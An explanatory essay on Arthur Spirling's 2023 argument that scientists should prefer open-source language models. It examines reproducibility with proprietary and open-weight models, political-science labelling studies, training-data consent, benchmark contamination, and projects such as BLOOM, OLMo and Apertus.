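# Arthur Spirling's argument that open-source language models are the ethical choice for science

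## Spirling and the 2023 argument

In April 2023 the political scientist Arthur Spirling argued in the journal *Nature* that scientists should build and use open-source language models instead of relying on proprietary ones. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to answer questions, write and classify. A proprietary model can be used only on its provider's terms, and the provider keeps its inner workings secret. Spirling's main complaints were that other researchers cannot reliably check results from such models and that nobody outside the company knows what texts they were trained on.

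Spirling's *Why open-source generative AI models are an ethical way forward for science* (2023) is a one-page comment published on 20 April in volume 616, on page 413. A library catalogue lists the same page under a shorter title, *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science*. This account of the comment's content is second-hand, based on the summary *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement* in the online magazine ChemistryViews, catalogue records that reproduce a few of the comment's sentences, and later papers that discuss it.

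### A political scientist who works with text

Spirling is a political methodologist, a specialist in the statistical methods political scientists use. Columbia University's profile *Arthur Spirling* lists a 2008 doctorate from the University of Rochester, posts at Harvard until 2015, and then a joint position in politics and data science at New York University. He was working there when the comment appeared. He is now Class of 1987 Professor of Politics at Princeton. Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026) names him as co-director, with Tom Griffiths, of the university's Data and Intelligent Systems initiative.

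Spirling's field is called "text as data", and its researchers turn speeches, manifestos and government records into numbers for statistical analysis. He directed the Program on Text Research at Harvard, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *Arthur Spirling To Join NYU This Fall As Joint Faculty*. When the Society for Political Methodology (2018) gave him its Emerging Scholar Award, the committee cited software he had co-developed for preparing texts for analysis, and a dataset on the UK parliament covering 100 years of votes, speeches, election results and careers.

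Researchers in this field often annotate texts, giving each one a label such as "left" or "right" so that they can count and analyse the labels. They then use the labels in a statistical model of something else, such as election results, and any labelling errors carry over into that model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, showed with three datasets that the choice of measure can flip the sign of a coefficient in the later analysis. A study of manifestos might then report that parties gain votes by moving left, or that they lose votes, depending on which program labelled the sentences. These researchers use a language model as a measuring instrument, so it matters a good deal who controls it and whether others can reuse it.

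### One task, two ways of running it

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences from party manifestos and wants a model to label each one "left", "right" or "neither".

The researcher can do this through a company's API, which lets a program send text to a model on someone else's computers and receive the output. The program sends each sentence with an instruction, called a prompt, and gets back a label, but the researcher never has a copy of the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed, or proprietary, model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and puts out text. The procedure may include more than the language model itself. For instance, a company can place its own instructions before the researcher's prompt or filter the answers before sending them back.

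Alternatively, the researcher can download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model is open-weight if others can download its weights and run it. Michaelov and colleagues also require a description of the model's architecture, the code to run it, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works on. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, note that a desktop, a laptop or a university cluster can run Meta's open-weight Llama models. With a local model, the 1,000 sentences can stay on the researcher's own machine.

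In its stricter sense, "open-source" describes a model released with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to build a close equivalent. In 2023 people often used the word more loosely, for almost any model whose weights they could get.

The difference between the API and the download matters when a second researcher wants to check the work a year later. Reproducibility means that the same data, code and model give the same result again. Suppose the first run labelled 420 of the 1,000 sentences "left". With downloaded weights, the second researcher loads the same file, so the weights are identical, and runs the same code. The output can still vary because of the temperature, the setting for how much chance enters a model's output, but a researcher can remove that chance by setting the temperature to zero. Michaelov and colleagues warn that differences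 in hardware and software can also shift the output, and advise researchers to report both.

With the API, the second researcher depends on the company still offering the same model. Companies run these models as commercial products, update them, and retire old ones. The same name can also refer to different versions. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, the name GPT-4o covered three dated versions of an OpenAI model, and the default could change from one to the next. If the second run yields 380 sentences labelled "left", the second researcher has no good way to tell whether the first researcher made a mistake or the company changed the model.

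Robustness, a separate property, means that a finding holds when a researcher uses another reasonable model or prompt on the same data. Disciplines do not agree on the vocabulary and swap the meanings of "replicability" and "reproducibility". Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, for example, use "replicability" for rerunning an analysis with the same data, code and model, and "reproducibility" for applying the same model to new data.

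### Language models in the spring of 2023

ChatGPT was then a few months old. Ollion, Shen and colleagues (2024) write in *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* that its release at the end of 2022 "thrust" large language models "into the limelight". Scientists took to it quickly. Hosseini, Horbach and colleagues (2025), in *Open Science at the generative AI turn*, cite a *Nature* survey from the summer of 2023 in which 31% of 3,838 postdoctoral researchers said they used chatbots in their work. Of these users, 63% had chatbots polish their prose and 56% had them help with code. Spirling's worry about checking results applies much less to polished prose than to 1,000 labelled sentences, because polished prose contains no measurement to rerun.

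The leading model of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4, was entirely closed, and researchers who build language technology had already begun to object. Earlier that April, in *3rd April 2023*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported that one of them, Anna Rogers, had written an essay calling for a rule that no paper in the field should have to compare its results with a model that is "not open and reasonably reproducible". Rogers was writing about research on the models themselves, while Spirling addressed scientists at large, many of whom only wanted to use a model as a tool.

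Open alternatives did exist. The leading example was BLOOM. According to ChemistryViews, the AI company Hugging Face built it with more than 1,000 volunteer researchers and some money from the French government. The model's own paper, *BLOOM* (2022), describes the collaboration, named BigScience, as "hundreds of researchers". It reports that BLOOM has 176 billion parameters (in effect, weights) and was trained for three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French government funds.

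The other two examples, LLaMA and OPT-175B, came from Meta. Meta at first gave LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case, but the full model later appeared online. By the time ChemistryViews summarised the comment, both models were free to use. Researchers could therefore run large models on their own machines in 2023, though two of these three models existed because one company had chosen to make and share them.

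### The argument in steps

The published accounts support the following reconstruction. The numbering and the wording are not Spirling's.

1. Scientific results must be open to checking by other researchers.
2. A company can change or withdraw a proprietary model at any time, so other researchers cannot reliably check results that depend on it.
3. Nobody outside the company knows which texts it trained the model on, so researchers cannot vouch for how the company obtained them.
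4. Open models can remedy both faults, if researchers pool effort and money to build them.

Therefore researchers should build and use open models.

Few scientists would dispute that results should be open to checking, but they may disagree about what a check must show. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe two standards in political science. Under the older one, which Gary King set out in 1995, a second researcher with the original data and code must be able to reproduce the results exactly. The other comes from a 2016 study in which Kenneth Benoit and colleagues paid online crowdworkers to label political texts. Researchers can't hire the same crowd twice, but the pooled labels approximate expert judgement, and a different crowd should produce similar ones. A company's model fails King's standard if its output varies from run to run, but it could still meet Benoit's if repeated runs and rival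 models gave similar labels. Spirling later studied how much these labels vary, in a six-month experiment with Alexis Palmer and Christopher Barrie that Palmer summarises in *Research*.

As quoted in the comment's catalogue abstract, Spirling warned that a second group trying to repeat a study done with a proprietary model cannot tell whether the company has kept the same training texts, "or even whether the technology will still be supported". If the company trains the model further on new texts, its weights change, and it may label the same sentence differently. ChemistryViews adds that a company may also change its business model. The complaint is as much about who controls the model as about what companies do. A proprietary model that gave steady answers for a year would weaken the complaint, but researchers would still have no assurance about the following year.

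Spirling also objected that the training texts might include direct messages between social media users, or material written by children who could not legally consent to sharing it. The abstract presents these as possibilities that researchers cannot rule out, and does not say that any company had used such material. This objection would stand even if a company froze its model and promised to keep it available permanently, because a model trained on texts that its makers had no right to use can still produce perfectly reproducible results.

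The two complaints, about reproducibility and consent, require different amounts of openness. Researchers can rerun a study with a saved copy of the weights, but the weights do not show what a model was trained on, so addressing the worry about private messages and children's writing also requires disclosure of the training data. Later readers have tended to take up the complaint about reproducibility. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera present the comment as a case for open-weight models, on the grounds that their output varies least and that researchers can save a version and reuse it. Their account leaves out the complaint about consent.

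Spirling wanted "massive collaborative projects" to produce open-source models for research. His example was CERN, the international particle physics organisation, in which many states share the cost of machines that none of their universities could afford. He called for governments to provide more grant money and for national and international coordination to start at once. BLOOM was some evidence that a large group of volunteers with access to a public supercomputer could produce a model of this size.

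Spirling thought that scientists can judge the dangers of such models better than anyone else, and that they "might need to be cautious" about a public release. So the openness he had in mind did not necessarily mean that everyone could download a model. A restricted release could still allow results to be checked, provided that any competent researcher who wanted to check one could obtain the weights. Meta first released LLaMA in roughly this way, except that the company decided who qualified.

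Spirling also concluded that academics, particularly those with a large social media following, "shouldn't be pushing others to use proprietary ...". The published accounts report no call for a ban. His later paper with Palmer and Smith, *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification* (2024), likewise allows for researchers who can defend their choice to use such models.

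### Difficulties that Spirling conceded

According to ChemistryViews, Spirling acknowledged several weaknesses in his remedy. One was that open models generally have less funding than proprietary ones. This was probably the most serious concession, since the remedy depends on somebody building models good enough that researchers will want to use them. He proposed addressing it by pooling resources and expertise across countries.

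He also thought universities would need codes of conduct and regulations for work with language models, but expected these to be clumsy at first and slow to develop and take effect. Until then, individual researchers would choose which models to use, which may be why he cared what prominent academics recommended.

The field also moved so fast that a version of a model could become obsolete within weeks or months. This does little harm to reproducibility, because an outdated open-weight model can still label the 1,000 sentences much as it did before. It is a bigger problem for the plan for a scientific CERN. BLOOM's training run alone took three and a half months, and a public project must first win grants and recruit partners, so it risks delivering a model after researchers have moved on to a better one. Spirling concluded that as many academics as possible should join the effort.

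Spirling's last concession concerned the open models that researchers already had. LLaMA and OPT-175B were available because Meta allowed it or failed to prevent it, and Spirling considered reliance on the benevolence of corporations unstable in the long run. This instability affects future models more than past results, because Meta cannot take back the copies that researchers have stored but can decline to release the next model. Researchers now have far more open models to choose from. Of the 23 model families that Stoltz and colleagues listed in 2026, 21 included open weights, among them families from Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The list also includes models from a Swiss national initiative and from non-profit groups such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, but most of the 21 families come from companies, any of which could stop releasing weights.

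## Can a result from a company's model be reproduced?

Spirling's second premise was that other researchers cannot reliably check a result that depends on a proprietary model. A rerun may not reproduce the original labels if the company has updated or retired the model, if the output is partly random, or if the model runs on different hardware or software. A researcher can guard against updates and retirement by saving a copy of the weights. Randomness and differences in hardware or software are harder to eliminate, because the researcher must also control the computer that runs the model.

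### Updates and retirement

The best-known evidence on updates is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a paper from the summer of 2023 by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. One task was to say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

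Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4 had become much worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a program that could do no arithmetic would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". They thought GPT-4's usual answer had changed but not its ability. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, and on this new test GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between March and June. The dispute matters less for reproducibility, because on either reading a researcher who repeated March's questions in June got different answers.

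Researchers can avoid some updates by asking for a dated version of a model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI silently updates the models behind names ending in "latest". Even a dated version is available only as long as the company supports it. Recording the exact version helps later researchers work out what happened, but it doesn't let them rerun a retired model.

Scientific software had this problem long before language models. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* (Dunn, Schultz and Musser, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,500 bioinformatics web services, which found that about a quarter were gone after roughly a decade. Another team tried to install 98 published tools for analysing biological data and failed with 28% of them. In many such cases, the code still existed but the software environment it needed was gone. Open-weight models are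 exposed to this problem too, since a file of weights is useless without software that can load it. But researchers can archive that software in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Nobody outside the company can do this for a proprietary model.

Some reruns do go well. The website of the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) describes one in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), which used models to place political texts on scales for six policy areas, such as immigration and the environment. When the researchers repeated the analysis three months later with the same models, the new results correlated above 0.95 with the old ones. This is good evidence that the texts kept their relative positions, but it doesn't rule out a uniform shift, because the correlation would still be 1 if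 every text had moved the same distance to the left. Three months is also a short time, and the models were all still available.

### Six months of repeated labelling

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling ran a longer test in their working paper *Replication for Language Models* (2024). Over six months, they repeatedly gave the same labelling tasks to crowd workers and language models. The models matched and sometimes exceeded the crowd workers' accuracy, but their performance varied between rounds to a degree the researchers call "unexpectedly and unacceptably high". They also found that in many cases nobody could rerun the language-model work at all.

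A model can be more accurate than crowd workers and still vary from month to month. Suppose crowd workers label 780 of the 1,000 manifesto sentences correctly every month, while a model labels 850 correctly in one month and 790 in the next. A study that used the first month's labels might report a link between ideology and votes that disappears with the second month's labels. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the variation in the experiment was large enough to affect both later estimates and their statistical significance. Barrie and his co-authors also ran the same task on different models and versions and again found sizable differences.

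Unlike the other models, a version of the open-weight model Llama that the team had installed on its own equipment varied less in its output than the crowd workers did.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera agree with most of the diagnosis, but they argue that the Llama result undercuts the way Barrie and his co-authors framed it. If the open-weight model was steadier than people, the problem may be proprietary models rather than language models in general. This is a fair criticism of the working paper's broad claims, and it strengthens Spirling's 2023 argument, which was about proprietary models. But the Llama result alone is weak support, because the model had open weights and also ran on the researchers' own machines, and the comparison cannot show which of the two made it steady.

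They also object that the comparison between models and people was lopsided. Barrie and his co-authors measured variation across several models but drew their human labels from a single pool of crowd workers, which will vary less than a set of different models. A fairer test would compare several models with several pools, or with a fresh group of research assistants each month. The objection weakens any claim that people are more consistent than models as a group. It applies less to the finding that one model's labels changed from month to month, because that comparison is between one model and one pool.

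Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide some evidence about people in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three, all doctoral students, each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies without discussing them. Thirteen language models and 165 crowd workers followed the same written instructions. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the crowd workers agreed with them much less. GPT-5.5 helped to draft the instructions, which could have favoured the models, but the main findings held in a check on three papers with detailed original instructions. Given the disagreement between the students and the crowd workers, a second pool of people might well have labelled Barrie and his co-authors' texts differently. The study doesn't measure how much a crowd's labels would change over six months.

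The most far-reaching objection is to the demand for identical output. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose running a labelling task many times and reporting the average and the spread. A replication succeeds if its results fall within margins set in advance, for instance two standard deviations either side of the original average. Suppose the first researcher ran the 1,000 sentences 20 times and found an average of 420 labelled "left", with a standard deviation of 6. The acceptable range would be 408 to 432, so a rerun that gave 415 would pass and one that gave 380 would fail.

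This is a sensible way to handle chance, and it is no stricter than the standard researchers apply to other methods with a random element. But it does little to address updates or retirement, because Timoneda and Vallejo Vera define the distribution for a fixed version of a model and a fixed prompt. If the company has changed the model, the second researcher is sampling from a different distribution, and if the company has retired it, the second researcher can't sample at all. The researcher who got 380 would know that the replication had failed but not why.

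### Open weights on someone else's computer

Large models need expensive hardware, so many researchers who choose an open-weight model pay another company to run it. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested this practice in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*. They used OpenRouter, which takes requests through a single API and passes each to one of many companies that host models. They had eight models classify sentences from British manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, across 33 of these companies. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware. In all, they collected about a million classifications.

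Through the routing service, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label all 100 times, depending on the model. Open weights and a temperature of zero were therefore not enough to make the labels reproducible, although researchers often hear that they are. The same task at temperature zero was perfectly reproducible on the team's own hardware.

At 26%, 260 of the 1,000 sentences would get the same label in all 100 runs, and the other 740 would change label at least once. Those 740 include sentences labelled "left" 99 times and "neither" once, as well as sentences that split evenly, so two particular runs could differ on far fewer than 740 labels. With the steadiest model, 80 sentences would change label at least once.

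Differences in how providers set up the same model explain only part of the variation in labels. For five of the eight models, Higton and colleagues found that most of the variation arose within providers, so a researcher who used only one provider would still have seen labels change.

Rounding is one reason a model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. At that setting, the model outputs the word, or piece of a word, with the highest score. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If "left" and "neither" have almost equal scores for a sentence, that difference can change which one the model outputs. A hosting company processes requests from many customers in batches, and Dunn and colleagues list batching among the causes of such differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical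 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the batch size, the number of graphics processors and their version can all change a model's responses significantly. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, because a rounding difference in an early step can change the steps that follow.

These results help explain why Llama's results stayed steady in the six-month experiment. Open weights alone would probably not have been enough, and running the model locally mattered too. The findings also matter for researchers trying to save money. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera say that researchers without a suitable machine can rent one for between 50 cents and $1.50 an hour, or pay a hosting service a very small amount per piece of text. Renting a machine is safer for reproducibility if the researcher controls its software and records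 the setup.

A researcher is better off with open weights than with a proprietary model, even when a hosting company runs them. Anyone who doubts the labels can download the weights and run the task locally. The new labels may not match the published ones exactly, but they will come from the same model, and others can then reproduce them.

### Stable labels can be wrong

A saved model that mislabels a sentence will mislabel it again next year. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, three times on a task about political advertising. They scored each run with F1, a measure of labelling performance that goes from 0 to 1. The scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 were very consistent but not very good.

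Errors of this kind can reverse a study's conclusion. In one test, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used tweets by members of the US Congress that people had already labelled as civil or uncivil. They ran a regression to estimate how incivility differed between the parties, accounting for each member's chamber and gender. With the human labels, the coefficient for Republicans was negative, meaning that their tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats' tweets. They then repeated the analysis with labels from five language models, each prompted with and without examples. All ten sets of labels gave a positive coefficient, the opposite of the result from the human labels. Eight of the ten results were statistically significant, so they would have looked reliable to a researcher who had only the model's labels.

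Open weights did not prevent this, because three of the five models were open-weight. It also does not happen with every dataset. In a second dataset, on threats in news articles, some models overstated or understated the trend over the years. In a third, on attack advertisements, the best models came close to the result from human labels. A researcher cannot tell in advance which kind of dataset they have.

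With either an open or a proprietary model, the researcher can label a random sample of the texts by hand and use it to correct the regression. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that this brought the estimates for the tweets close to the benchmark, even for a model that had mislabelled 48% of them. But with only 10% or 20% of the texts labelled by hand, the corrected estimates were much more uncertain, so a study could miss a relationship that exists.

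A larger comparison suggests that disagreement over labels is common. Eddie Yang and colleagues had 15 open-weight and proprietary language models relabel data from 14 political science papers. The original labels came from people or older machine-learning programs. In posts about the results, Yang (2025) described agreement with the original labels as "pretty low" and agreement among the language models as only moderate, and said that larger models did better.

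Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. This seems hard to reconcile with the disagreement Yang's team reported, but the two studies made different comparisons. Yang's team compared the models with labels already in the published data, some of which came from other programs. Nakamura's team gave new human coders and models identical instructions. They found that models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the human coders, and that clearer instructions increased agreement. Some of the disagreement that Yang reported may therefore come from ambiguous texts or vague instructions rather than mistakes by the models. Whichever label is more defensible, replacing one with the other can still change a regression coefficient.

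Comparing several models is an easy check, but it can give false reassurance because models can share the same errors. Yang found that when models agreed more with each other, they also tended to agree more with the original labels. But in the tweets data, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the five best-performing model setups all got the same 298 tweets wrong, about a tenth of the total. Across pairs of these setups, both mislabelled an average of 52% of the tweets that at least one got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 13%.

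### When the model only writes the code

In all these examples, a language model produces the data. Dunn and colleagues distinguish this from using a model to write the software that produces the data. They call a model "on the data path" if data pass through it when the analysis runs, and "off the data path" if it only helped to make something the analysis uses, such as a program. Their test is whether another researcher can rerun the published analysis, from inputs to results, without a language model.

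Dunn and colleagues illustrate this with a routine biology task, filtering a file of genetic sequences to keep only those above a certain length. A researcher can give a model the file and ask for the long sequences, but reproducing the output then requires the same model. Or the researcher can ask the model for a short program that does the filtering. Anyone can then read, archive and run that program without the model, even if the model was proprietary and the company has since retired it. The researcher still has to check that the program is correct, and Dunn and colleagues warn against accepting generated code without reading it closely.

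Spirling's premise therefore applies much more strongly to some uses than to others. It applies fully to the 1,000 manifesto sentences if a company's model labels them. If the researcher publishes the labels, others can rerun the regression, but they still cannot repeat the labelling. The researcher could instead ask the model to write a program that labels sentences by counting keywords. Anyone could rerun that program, but it can make the measurement worse, since Nakamura and colleagues note that such mechanical rules usually capture a concept less well than careful reading does.

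The premise is weak where a model only helps to write an analysis script. An analysis run by an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, depends on the model if the model chooses the steps again on each run. But if the researcher records the steps and turns them into a fixed program, others can rerun the analysis without the model.

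## Unknown training data and degrees of openness

Saving a copy of a model makes a study easier to repeat, but it does not address Spirling's other complaint, that researchers cannot vouch for training texts they know nothing about. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) lists undisclosed training data as one reason studies with language models are hard to reproduce, and notes that even "open" models often have this problem. Developers still often keep these texts secret, so Spirling's factual claim holds for many models, but it is less clear why a company's secrecy should stop a researcher from using its model.

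### Why the data might be the researcher's problem

The ethical worries are about consent, privacy and copyright. People who posted on a forum or messaged a friend did not agree to help train a commercial product. A model can also repeat passages of its training text word for word, so a private message could turn up in an answer to a stranger. Companies may also have copied books and articles without permission. Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) mention the scraping of copyrighted material in *LLMs in Qualitative Research*, their guide for scholars who analyse interviews and similar texts.

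Researchers who use a company's model may share responsibility for any wrong in the company's choice of training texts. Researchers work under rules that companies do not. A researcher who wanted to analyse children's private messages, for example, would normally need approval from an ethics committee and consent from the parents. If a company has trained a model on such messages, a researcher who uses the model benefits from them without that approval or consent. It seems wrong for researchers to get around a rule by relying on someone who ignores it. Researchers who pay for the model also reward the company for how it gathered its data, and those who recommend it lend the company their reputation.

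The comparison with ethics review is loose, because those rules mainly protect the people whom researchers study. A researcher who uses a model to label 1,000 manifesto sentences is not studying the people whose messages may be in the training data, and the labels "left", "right" and "neither" do not expose anyone. The comparison would be much closer if the researcher asked the model to imitate how teenagers write to each other and then analysed the results.

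The argument about payment doesn't depend on that comparison. But one laboratory's fees make little difference to a large company, so the argument works better as an appeal to academics as a group, which is how Spirling used it.

Spirling said that private messages and children's writing might be in the training data, but a duty to avoid everything that might have an unethical origin would rule out much besides language models. Still, the company behind a model could settle the matter by publishing a description of its data, and scientists normally have to say where their materials came from. These points seem to justify preferring a documented model when one will do the job, but they don't show that every use of an undocumented model is wrong.

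### When the test texts were in the training data

Secret training data would cause a scientific problem even if every writer had consented. Researchers usually check a model by comparing its labels with human labels for the same texts. If the company trained the model on those texts and labels, a problem known as contamination, the model may reproduce the labels from memory, which would make its measured accuracy too high.

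Suppose the researcher tests a model on manifesto sentences from a published, hand-labelled dataset, and it gets 95% of them right. The researcher then expects about 50 errors in the 1,000 new sentences. But if the model had memorised the published labels, its accuracy on new sentences might be only 80%. The model would then make about 200 errors, and the researcher could not have known this from the test result.

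*Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024), a critical review of common claims about language models, collects evidence of contamination. A shared index of suspected and confirmed cases had 375 entries at the time. The paper also cites a study in which OpenAI's models did better on older tests than on newer ones. The older tests may have been easier, but contamination would produce the same pattern, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart without seeing the training data.

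New test questions help, but Rogers and Luccioni argue that they do not fully solve the problem. A new question may closely resemble an old one, and searching the public web cannot rule this out because the company may have trained on unpublished text. OpenAI stopped using API data for training by default only in the spring of 2023, so researchers who had earlier tried their hardest test cases on GPT-3 may have given them to the company as training data.

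Open weights do not prevent contamination either. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers so that it gives more of them. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, cite studies of open-weight models in which rewards unrelated to correctness raised test scores as much as rewards for correct answers did. The models could hardly have learned to solve the problems from such rewards. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the higher scores to test questions already being in the training data, which the developers had not disclosed.

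In a labelling study, the hand-labelled random sample that can correct a regression also protects fairly well against contamination, if the researcher keeps the labels private until the model has finished labelling. The model cannot have memorised labels that did not exist when the company trained it. Contamination is therefore a more serious objection to published league tables of models than to a carefully checked study of manifestos.

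### What open weights leave hidden

Models differ in how much other researchers can do with them:

| | Can others rerun it? | Can they inspect it? | Can they examine its training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Only while the company offers the same version | No, they see only the output | No |
| Open-weight model with secret data | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes, but not how the training went | No |
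| Model with published data and code | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes, including the training code | Yes |

Open weights largely address Spirling's complaint about reproducibility, but not his complaint about consent. A researcher who switches to an open-weight model may no longer be paying the company, but still cannot say whose writing was used to train the model.

Researchers who have a model's weights still cannot look up what it was trained on. They can follow the calculations inside the model as it labels a sentence, or train it further and see what changes, but the weights are billions of numbers with no readable list of sources. Getting the model to recite a passage is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but a passage it does not recite may also have been there.

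Advocates of openness sometimes ask for more than their argument supports. In *The benefits of open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2026) discusses Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. Nearly a hundred papers had used Codex when OpenAI announced in March 2023, a month before Spirling's comment, that it would discontinue the model. Blankvoort concludes that researchers should use "strictly open-source models wherever possible" because they can then keep their own copies, but keeping a copy requires only open weights. The case for strict open source has to rest on what people can learn from the data and code.

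Few models are open-source in the strict sense, which also requires information about the training data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) write in *Apertus*, the technical report on a Swiss model, that most of today's open models are only open-weight. The developers of these models often reveal little about the training data beyond its size.

Open-source licences traditionally let people use a program for any purpose, but BLOOM, the volunteer-built model that served as an example in 2023, has a "Responsible AI License" that forbids certain uses. Koth (2025), in *There is a Model for That*, still calls BLOOM open-source, while Rogers and Luccioni say the licence means it strictly is not.

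Rogers and Luccioni object to using closed models as baselines, the models against which researchers compare a new method, and recommend "open-source or at least open-access" models instead. They do not think that researchers should use only open-source models. They argue that openness can refer to the code, the weights, the licence or the training data, and that different research questions call for different kinds. The French company Mistral disclosed more about the design of its first model than OpenAI did about GPT-4, but did not disclose the training data. BLOOM's makers documented their data much better, which makes BLOOM "an excellent object of research" despite its licence. (Luccioni works for Hugging Face, which led the BLOOM project.) Rogers and Luccioni advise researchers to use the most transparent model available.

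For scientists, this is a better rule than insisting on the label "open-source". BLOOM's licence bans harmful uses, but anyone can still rerun a study of manifestos with the model or look through its training data. Nobody can look through training data that are kept secret, however permissive the model's licence is.

### Models with published data

The best-known family of models with published data is OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *OLMo* (2024) introduced models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, along with their training data and code, under a licence that allows almost any use. The paper names BLOOM and Pythia, a set of models from EleutherAI, as the most open models before it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a second generation with up to 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released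 the data for every stage of its training, as well as checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

With such a model, the manifesto researcher can search the training data for the test sentences and their labels, and choose other sentences if they are there. The search can miss paraphrases, which are harder to find than copies, but it provides evidence that others can check instead of only a suspicion. Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used its open models and data to study gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text.

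Publishing training data does not mean that the people who wrote it agreed to its use. Olmo 3's training data includes text from web crawls, which are bulk copies of websites. Because the data is public, people can look for their own writing and object, which they cannot do with GPT-4. But unless the developers filter the data well, publishing it can also make private messages easier for others to find.

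The makers of Apertus tried harder to respect consent. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs to keep out. Developers who honour these files at all usually follow the version in force when a crawler copied the site, even if the owner has since changed it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead collected the files as they stood in January 2025, for the million English and million non-English web domains that contributed the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they deleted its text from the entire collection, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest.

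This still falls far short of the consent a researcher would need from a human subject. If the team could not find a robots.txt file, it treated the site's text as usable. Where there is a file, whoever runs the website decides what it allows. A forum's owner can leave the site open to AI crawlers without asking the teenagers who post there, who are the kind of writers Spirling was worried about.

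The privacy measures have similar limits. The team's software replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. It found them by their format, so it could not detect names or stories about someone's illness, which have no fixed format. The team did not apply this filter to mathematical texts and code because it raised too many false alarms there.

The team also changed the training to stop the model from memorising passages. During training, a model predicts the next piece of text and adjusts its weights when it is wrong. Apertus's training skipped this adjustment for about 2% of the pieces, which leaves gaps in any passage the model might otherwise memorise. The team tested the method by inserting extracts from old books into the training data up to 128 times each, and found that it largely prevented word-for-word recall.

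Apertus therefore reduces the ethical problem without removing it. A researcher or an ethics committee can read what the team did and judge whether it was enough, which they cannot do with an undocumented model.

### Who should build them

Published training data and code do more than open weights to reduce the dependence on corporations that worried Spirling. If Meta stopped releasing models, researchers could not train a successor to Llama in the same way, because they do not have the data. If Ai2 closed, another institute with enough computers could continue its work from the published data and code.

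Two years after Spirling, Koth called for public AI infrastructure, meaning models and computers that are permanently accessible and accountable to the public, as libraries are. Governments have since paid for some of this infrastructure. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a project led by Ai2 to build fully open models for science. According to NSF, the agency will contribute $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million, slightly more than half of the total.

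NSF says that building powerful models now costs more than university laboratories can afford. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which took 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, would cost $2.75 million at market prices. That figure includes little of the earlier experimentation.

Universities can train smaller models themselves. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says the main training of the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight processors. A university department could repeat that training from the published data, and so check how the model was made as well as what it does.

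In Switzerland, two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They trained it on up to 4,096 processors and released it in September 2025 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* lists version 1.5, in the same two sizes, for October 2026. Spirling had conceded that a model could become obsolete within weeks or months, and 13 months passed between these versions. Ibrahim (2026) still reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the model had passed four million downloads, despite weaknesses on key tasks.

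None of this amounts to the CERN for language models that Spirling wanted. NSF funds the Ai2 project through a programme for mid-sized infrastructure, and spoke of American leadership and "global AI dominance" when announcing it. The Swiss team advertises Apertus as a model for "sovereign AI". Koth warns that such national programmes may lead countries to restrict access to what they build, when science needs them to share it. So far, both projects have shared what they built. In one test of their changes to the design of Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues repeated a short part of OLMo 2's training, for which Ai2 had published the data and code.

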